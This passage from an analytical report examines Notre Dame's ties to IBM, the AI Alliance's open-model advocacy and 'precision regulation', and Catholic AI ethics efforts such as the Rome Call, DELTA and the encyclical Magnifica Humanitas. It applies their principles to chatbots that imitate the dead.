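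Another objection is that openness suits the Alliance's sponsors commercially. In 2023 IBM and Meta were both trying to catch up with OpenAI. Free models reduce what rivals can charge for theirs, while IBM can still sell the software and consulting that companies need to use the free ones. The same objection applies to the chip programme. The Alliance's 2024 slides describe the "gravity" of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as part of the challenge for anyone who wants a choice of hardware. Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel were founding members, and Datanami pointed out that Nvidia was absent.

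Commercial motives do not make the argument wrong. Companies with closed models also profit from keeping them closed, and Weiss reported that they cited both competition and safety as reasons. Lazzaro also said that members such as CERN and the National Science Foundation, which do not sell AI models, provide balance. A better test is whether the sponsors stay open when openness puts them at a disadvantage.

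Meta's record on this is mixed. Its licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, which excluded its largest rivals from free use. Lazzaro quoted researchers who called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest".

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive open-source licence. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that a few companies or governments should not control advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He promised developers only a way to access the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. If that means using it on Meta's servers, Meta is treating its stronger model much as closed companies treat theirs. That may be prudent, but it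 does not fit easily with his warning about concentrated control.

### Precision regulation and what a university endorses

One of the Alliance's aims is to inform the public and policymakers about "benefits, risks, solutions and precision regulation for AI". Notre Dame's announcement repeats the phrase almost word for word. Precision regulation is IBM's term for laws that govern risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under this approach, a bank using a model to decide loans would have to show that its decisions were fair, but the model's developer would not need a licence to train or publish it.

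The case for this policy is reasonable, because the same model can summarise a novel or reject a mortgage application, and only the second use calls for strict rules. But the policy favours companies that publish models, since most of the legal duties fall on whoever uses the models. It also works badly against the misuse that critics of open release fear most. A bank will probably obey a rule about lending, but someone planning a cyberattack will ignore a rule against it, and by then it is too late to withdraw the model.

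Notre Dame's announcement does not explain the term or say that it comes from IBM. The university may have copied the coalition's wording, as university press offices often do. The announcement also quotes the Alliance's criticism of companies with "a closed, proprietary vision for the AI industry". Together, the two passages attach Notre Dame's name to one side of a dispute between companies, though neither proves that the university has a policy on AI regulation.

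Membership involves some endorsement. The AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?* lists what candidates should do, including share the Alliance's values, have their executives' support and add to the Alliance's influence. A university that joins therefore accepts the general case for openness and lends its reputation to that case. It does not have to agree with every position the Alliance takes, and its professors remain free to argue against releasing a model.

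IBM benefits from that reputation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made to the US government. It gave IBM credit for sharing information with other companies on the grounds that IBM belonged to the Alliance.

Since Notre Dame joined, supporting research has also become harder to separate from supporting lobbying. Advocacy was part of the plan early on, and the 2024 slides listed the IBM Policy Lab, part of the company's government relations programme, as an example of an Alliance project. The trade association came later, and universities in the Community have no vote in it unless they join separately. On its recruitment page, the Association warns that regulation could block open models and advertises "200+ member organizations". That is about the size of the whole Alliance, so it probably includes universities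 that never joined the Association. If Notre Dame is still a member of the Alliance, the Association is probably counting it among its supporters.

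## Catholic AI ethics initiatives that involve Notre Dame or IBM

Notre Dame and IBM have both signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles launched in 2020. Among the main Catholic AI initiatives involving either institution, only the Rome Call has clearly included the university, the company and the Lab. The others involve Notre Dame or its professors, some of whom also hold positions at the Lab.

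| Initiative | Notre Dame | IBM | The Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Call for AI Ethics | Signed in October 2022 | Signed in February 2020 | Hosted the 2022 summit |
| DELTA, a Christian framework for AI | Created it and runs it | No known part | No known part, but belongs to the same institute |
| A Vatican research group's book on human agency | Paul Scherz co-led it | No known part | Scherz is a program chair |
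| *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter on AI | Tim Weninger probably attended preparatory meetings | No known part | Weninger is a program chair |
| US bishops' task force on AI | Meghan Sullivan is a consultant | No known part | Sullivan sits on the steering committee |

### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on February 28, 2020, along with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government, according to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). The Rome Call website lists six principles that signatories commit to: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Accountability means someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. Inclusion means AI must not discriminate, "because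 every human being has equal dignity".

The document also encourages new regulation, especially of facial recognition, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pontifical Academy for Life, tech companies call for ethical use of AI*. IBM withdrew from general-purpose facial recognition later that year, but the timing alone does not show that the Call influenced the decision.

The Call has no means of enforcement. At the launch, Fortune (2020) predicted that critics would find it vague and impractical, and noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed. If a signatory sold a biased hiring tool, rejected applicants could cite the Call when criticizing the company, but they could not use it to force an investigation or a penalty.

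Signing the Call required little of IBM, which has said that its own Principles for Trust and Transparency also contain the Call's six principles.

Notre Dame signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on October 27, 2022, at the end of a two-day summit for universities on its campus. The Academy, IBM and Notre Dame organised the summit, and the Lab hosted it. Representatives of 36 universities attended and eight universities signed, according to the Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The signatories included public institutions such as the universities of Florida and Johannesburg.

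IBM executives had prominent roles at the summit. Francesca Rossi was one of three hosts, and Darío Gil spoke at the signing ceremony alongside the Academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, according to Notre Dame News' *Notre Dame to sign Rome Call for AI Ethics*. Betsy Greytok was among the first day's speakers and moderators, according to The Observer's *Notre Dame hosts Rome Call for AI Ethics summit* (2022).

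At the summit, Joseph Glover, the University of Florida's provost, described software that detects when a student is under stress or likely to drop a class, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Glover asked what the university should do with this information, which the student may not know. The six principles require such software to be unbiased and secure, but they offer less guidance on whether a tutor should contact the student.

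Participants suggested sharing a catalogue of courses and asking accrediting bodies to make AI ethics a required subject. Notre Dame expected the universities to keep collaborating regularly. It is unclear how much of this happened, and the Lab's latest annual report does not mention the Call.

### DELTA

Sullivan launched DELTA at Notre Dame in September 2025. Notre Dame's *What is DELTA?* explains its five principles:

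- Dignity: people have worth because God made them in his image, whatever their intelligence or economic value.
- Embodiment: people live in bodies and communities, and they die. AI must not obscure the importance of physical presence.
- Love: AI can simulate care but cannot replace mutual relationships.
- Transcendence: worship, beauty and wonder draw people towards something beyond what they can make or sell.
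- Agency: people need to exercise moral responsibility, and some decisions belong only to human consciences.

DELTA provides courses, events and other resources for teachers, clergy, journalists, technology leaders and the public. Notre Dame's home page for DELTA, *What does it mean to be human in an age of AI?*, describes its subject as "human formation", a religious term for developing a person's character. Notre Dame staff consulted technologists, educators and students in about 200 calls and held focus groups in San Francisco, Boston, Washington and on campus.

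Lilly Endowment, a private foundation in Indianapolis, funds Notre Dame's work on a faith-based ethical framework for AI. It first gave $539,000 for a year of planning (Inside INdiana Business, *Notre Dame lands grant to create faith-based ethical framework for AI*). It then awarded $50.8 million, the largest grant Notre Dame has received from a private foundation (The Observer, *University receives $50.8 million grant for AI ethics*, 2026). The second grant pays for a national network, a university course, and hubs in Silicon Valley and the Northeast.

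IBM does not appear to be involved in DELTA. Notre Dame names only Lilly as its funder, and mentions the Lab only as another unit of the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good. When Notre Dame announced the launch summit, it named Google, Microsoft and Apple among the companies whose executives would attend. It also mentioned "many other organizations", so people from IBM may have been there.

Sullivan directs the institute that contains both DELTA and the Lab, but the two have different sponsors. Lilly's grant is about two and a half times IBM's ten-year commitment to the Lab, so the institute probably does not depend on IBM for its work on AI.

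DELTA's emphasis on character may still suit technology companies, because they can welcome it without changing anything they sell. Julia French, the grant's program manager, told The Observer that there is "not much that we can do to mitigate its rollout", and that people can focus instead on who they will be when they choose whether and how to use AI.

### Church work by people at the Lab

Two of the Lab's three program chairs have contributed to Vatican work on AI. Scherz, a theologian, led the work on *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025) with Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University. They wrote it with the AI Research Group, North American scholars who work under the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture.

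According to Santa Clara University's *What makes us human in the age of AI*, the group grew out of Pope Francis's request that Bishop Paul Tighe find out who was building AI and who was thinking seriously about its ethics. Tighe visited American Catholic institutions, including Notre Dame and Santa Clara.

The book disputes the promise that AI will strengthen human agency by freeing people from dull tasks. This promise "rings hollow" when technology companies try to manipulate consumers, according to a Notre Dame News article quoted in *New research from Notre Dame theologian and Vatican working group* (Currier, 2026).

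The Lab's annual report presents the book as the main achievement of Scherz's first year as a program chair. This is some evidence that IBM's money does not keep critics of the industry out of the Lab. The evidence is limited because IBM sells mainly to other organisations, so criticism of how companies manipulate consumers applies more to its competitors.

Weninger, who studies social media, took part in meetings that "informed a papal encyclical on humans and AI", according to the annual report. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. The report does not name this one, but it is almost certainly *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, released on May 25, 2026. Weninger's contribution is unclear.

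On October 16, 2026, the US bishops' conference named Sullivan one of three lay consultants to its Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, according to Heinzekehr's *Notre Dame faculty member appointed consultant to USCCB task force*. Bishop Oscar Cantù of San Jose, in Silicon Valley, chairs the task force, which has seven other bishops. The task force will promote policies that protect workers, families, religious liberty and democratic institutions, among other things.

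Some of those policies could affect IBM, and Sullivan sits on the steering committee of a lab that IBM funds. Notre Dame's announcement describes her work on DELTA and credits Lilly, but does not mention the Lab or IBM. The bishops may well know about her role from other sources.

### What *Magnifica Humanitas* asks of companies

The Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) covers schools, weapons, digital dependency and new forms of slavery as well as the technology industry. Its requests to companies fall into four areas.

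The first is design. Notre Dame computer scientist Nitesh Chawla pointed to Leo's statement that social justice must "shape the very design" of AI systems. Chawla told Notre Dame that Leo also wants responsibility "clearly defined at every stage". Under this standard, the developer of a medical model would check before release whether it works for poorer patients and establish who is responsible for its mistakes.

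In DELTA's *AI Gets Religion*, Sullivan explained that Leo's encyclical treats unemployment as a grave evil, especially when companies cause it by automating for profit. Leo calls for social criteria for judging new AI, continuous retraining for workers, and ways to hold corporations to their commitments on employees' dignity.

In the encyclical, Leo also expresses concern for people outside the company, including miners who extract rare earths for computer chips, workers who filter disturbing images from training data, and people who live near large data centres. He objects that a few private companies, rather than democratic governments, make the most important decisions about which AI to develop and release.

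The encyclical's section on work is probably the most awkward for IBM, which sells AI agents to other companies. If an insurer used such agents to halve its claims department and offered the dismissed staff no retraining, it would be ignoring what Leo asks, even if the software were accurate, secure and fair to customers. The Lab's 2026 grants also concern dignity at work, but the Lab does not attribute that theme to the encyclical.

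### How the three sets of principles compare

IBM's principles are that AI should augment human abilities, be transparent, fair and robust, and protect privacy. The table matches them with the closest principles in the Rome Call and DELTA.

| Question | IBM | Rome Call | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people understand the system? | Transparency | Transparency | – |
| Does it treat people equally? | Fairness | Inclusion, impartiality | Dignity |
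| Does it work dependably? | Robustness | Reliability | – |
| Does it protect data? | Privacy | Security and privacy | – |
| Who answers for its actions? | – | Accountability | Agency |
| What should people keep doing themselves? | Human augmentation | – | Agency |
| How does it affect relationships and the search for meaning? | – | – | Embodiment, love, transcendence |

IBM and the Rome Call agree on most of what a well-made system should do. IBM also lists accountability among its principles when it discusses the Call. The main difference is that the Call gives a moral reason for equal treatment. By its reasoning, unfairly rejecting loan applicants violates their equal dignity even if it costs the lender nothing.

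*DELTA*, from the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good, describes safety, privacy and transparency as an "ethical floor" that Christian institutions must look beyond. Unlike IBM's principles, which are mostly about the AI system, DELTA's five principles are mostly about the people who use it.

This makes DELTA useful for deciding whether to use a product at all, but difficult to turn into an audit. Engineers can't test whether a chatbot fosters love the way they can measure whether a model makes more mistakes about women than about men. Sullivan wants people of all faiths to be able to use the framework, and someone who rejects its theology can still accept that people have dignity. Transcendence is harder to separate from religion because DELTA describes it partly in terms of worship and God's gifts.

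### Chatbots that imitate the dead

One of the Lab's January 2025 grants supported research on "ghostbots", chatbots that use a dead person's messages, emails and videos to imitate that person. Joseph Davis of the University of Virginia, Micah Lott of Boston College and William Hasselberger of the Catholic University of Portugal led the project, with Scherz as the Notre Dame collaborator. The team held a conference in Lisbon and is preparing a special issue of the journal *Social Research*.

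The Lab's annual report contains no conclusions from the project, so the example below applies the principles independently. IBM, the Vatican, DELTA and the researchers may disagree with it.

Suppose a widow gives a company ten years of her late husband's messages, and it sells her a chatbot that writes as he did. IBM's principles would require the company to explain how the chatbot works, protect the messages and keep it from inventing cruel memories. Privacy would be the hardest requirement to meet, because the husband may never have agreed to this use and the friends whose messages are in the archive did not. If he had consented and the company removed his friends' messages, a well-made chatbot could probably satisfy IBM's principles.

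The Rome Call would also require someone to take responsibility if the chatbot encouraged the widow to harm herself. Its emphasis on vulnerable people would be a reason to regulate how companies sell such products to the recently bereaved.

DELTA raises doubts even about a ghostbot that works perfectly. Embodiment includes mortality, and a chatbot that replies as her husband every evening may make his death harder for the widow to accept. Love is mutual, but the chatbot needs nothing from her and cannot be hurt by her. Sullivan (2025) made a related point in *Embodiment*, that people who ask ordinary chatbots for advice miss a chance to connect with another person. The principle of agency would also count against a subscription service that sent the widow affectionate messages whenever she stopped using it.

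These principles do not necessarily rule out every ghostbot. A family might grow closer by using one together at an anniversary to hear old stories in a familiar style. A widow with no friends or relatives nearby might also find comfort in one at three in the morning, when advice to seek human company is of little use. Respect for her agency is a reason to let her choose, but embodiment and love are reasons to discourage her from using it. DELTA's summary of its principles does not rank them, so users would have to judge which matters most.

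### What companies and the Church gain

An objection to initiatives such as the Rome Call is that they let companies use the Church's moral authority while committing to little. IBM's case fits this fairly well. It signed a document that had no enforcement and set out principles IBM already claimed to hold, and it later helped organise the summit at which universities added their names. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company's signature affirmed its commitment to ethical AI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020). Customers might take the signature as evidence of good conduct, although nobody had checked how the company behaved.

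The Church can also have practical interests in good relations with these companies. Catholic News Agency reported that in the week of the signing, Bambino Gesù, the Holy See's children's hospital in Rome, announced plans to work with IBM to develop a database using AI. There is no evidence that either agreement depended on the other, and the hospital may have good medical reasons to work with IBM.

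Supporters of engagement reply that the Church cannot influence people who build AI without talking to them. Some of those people seem to want to talk. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and an atheist, spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he argued that technology leaders need to hear from people not motivated by the industry's vast sums of money. Sullivan attended an Anthropic summit in March 2026 on the moral development of its chatbot, Claude. She has also described a closed-door Vatican meeting in late 2025 where a non-Catholic technology leader came to early Mass and told her he wanted to keep in touch with what people have always cared about.

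The encyclical supports this reply. Leo criticised the power of AI companies only months after the Vatican had met privately with prominent people from the industry, though those meetings may have softened some passages. Companies also do not sign an encyclical, so they cannot cite their signatures as proof of good behaviour. Olah's place on the stage may still have given Anthropic some of the same benefit.

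Neither IBM nor the Pontifical Academy for Life appears to have named a product that IBM changed or withdrew because of the Rome Call.
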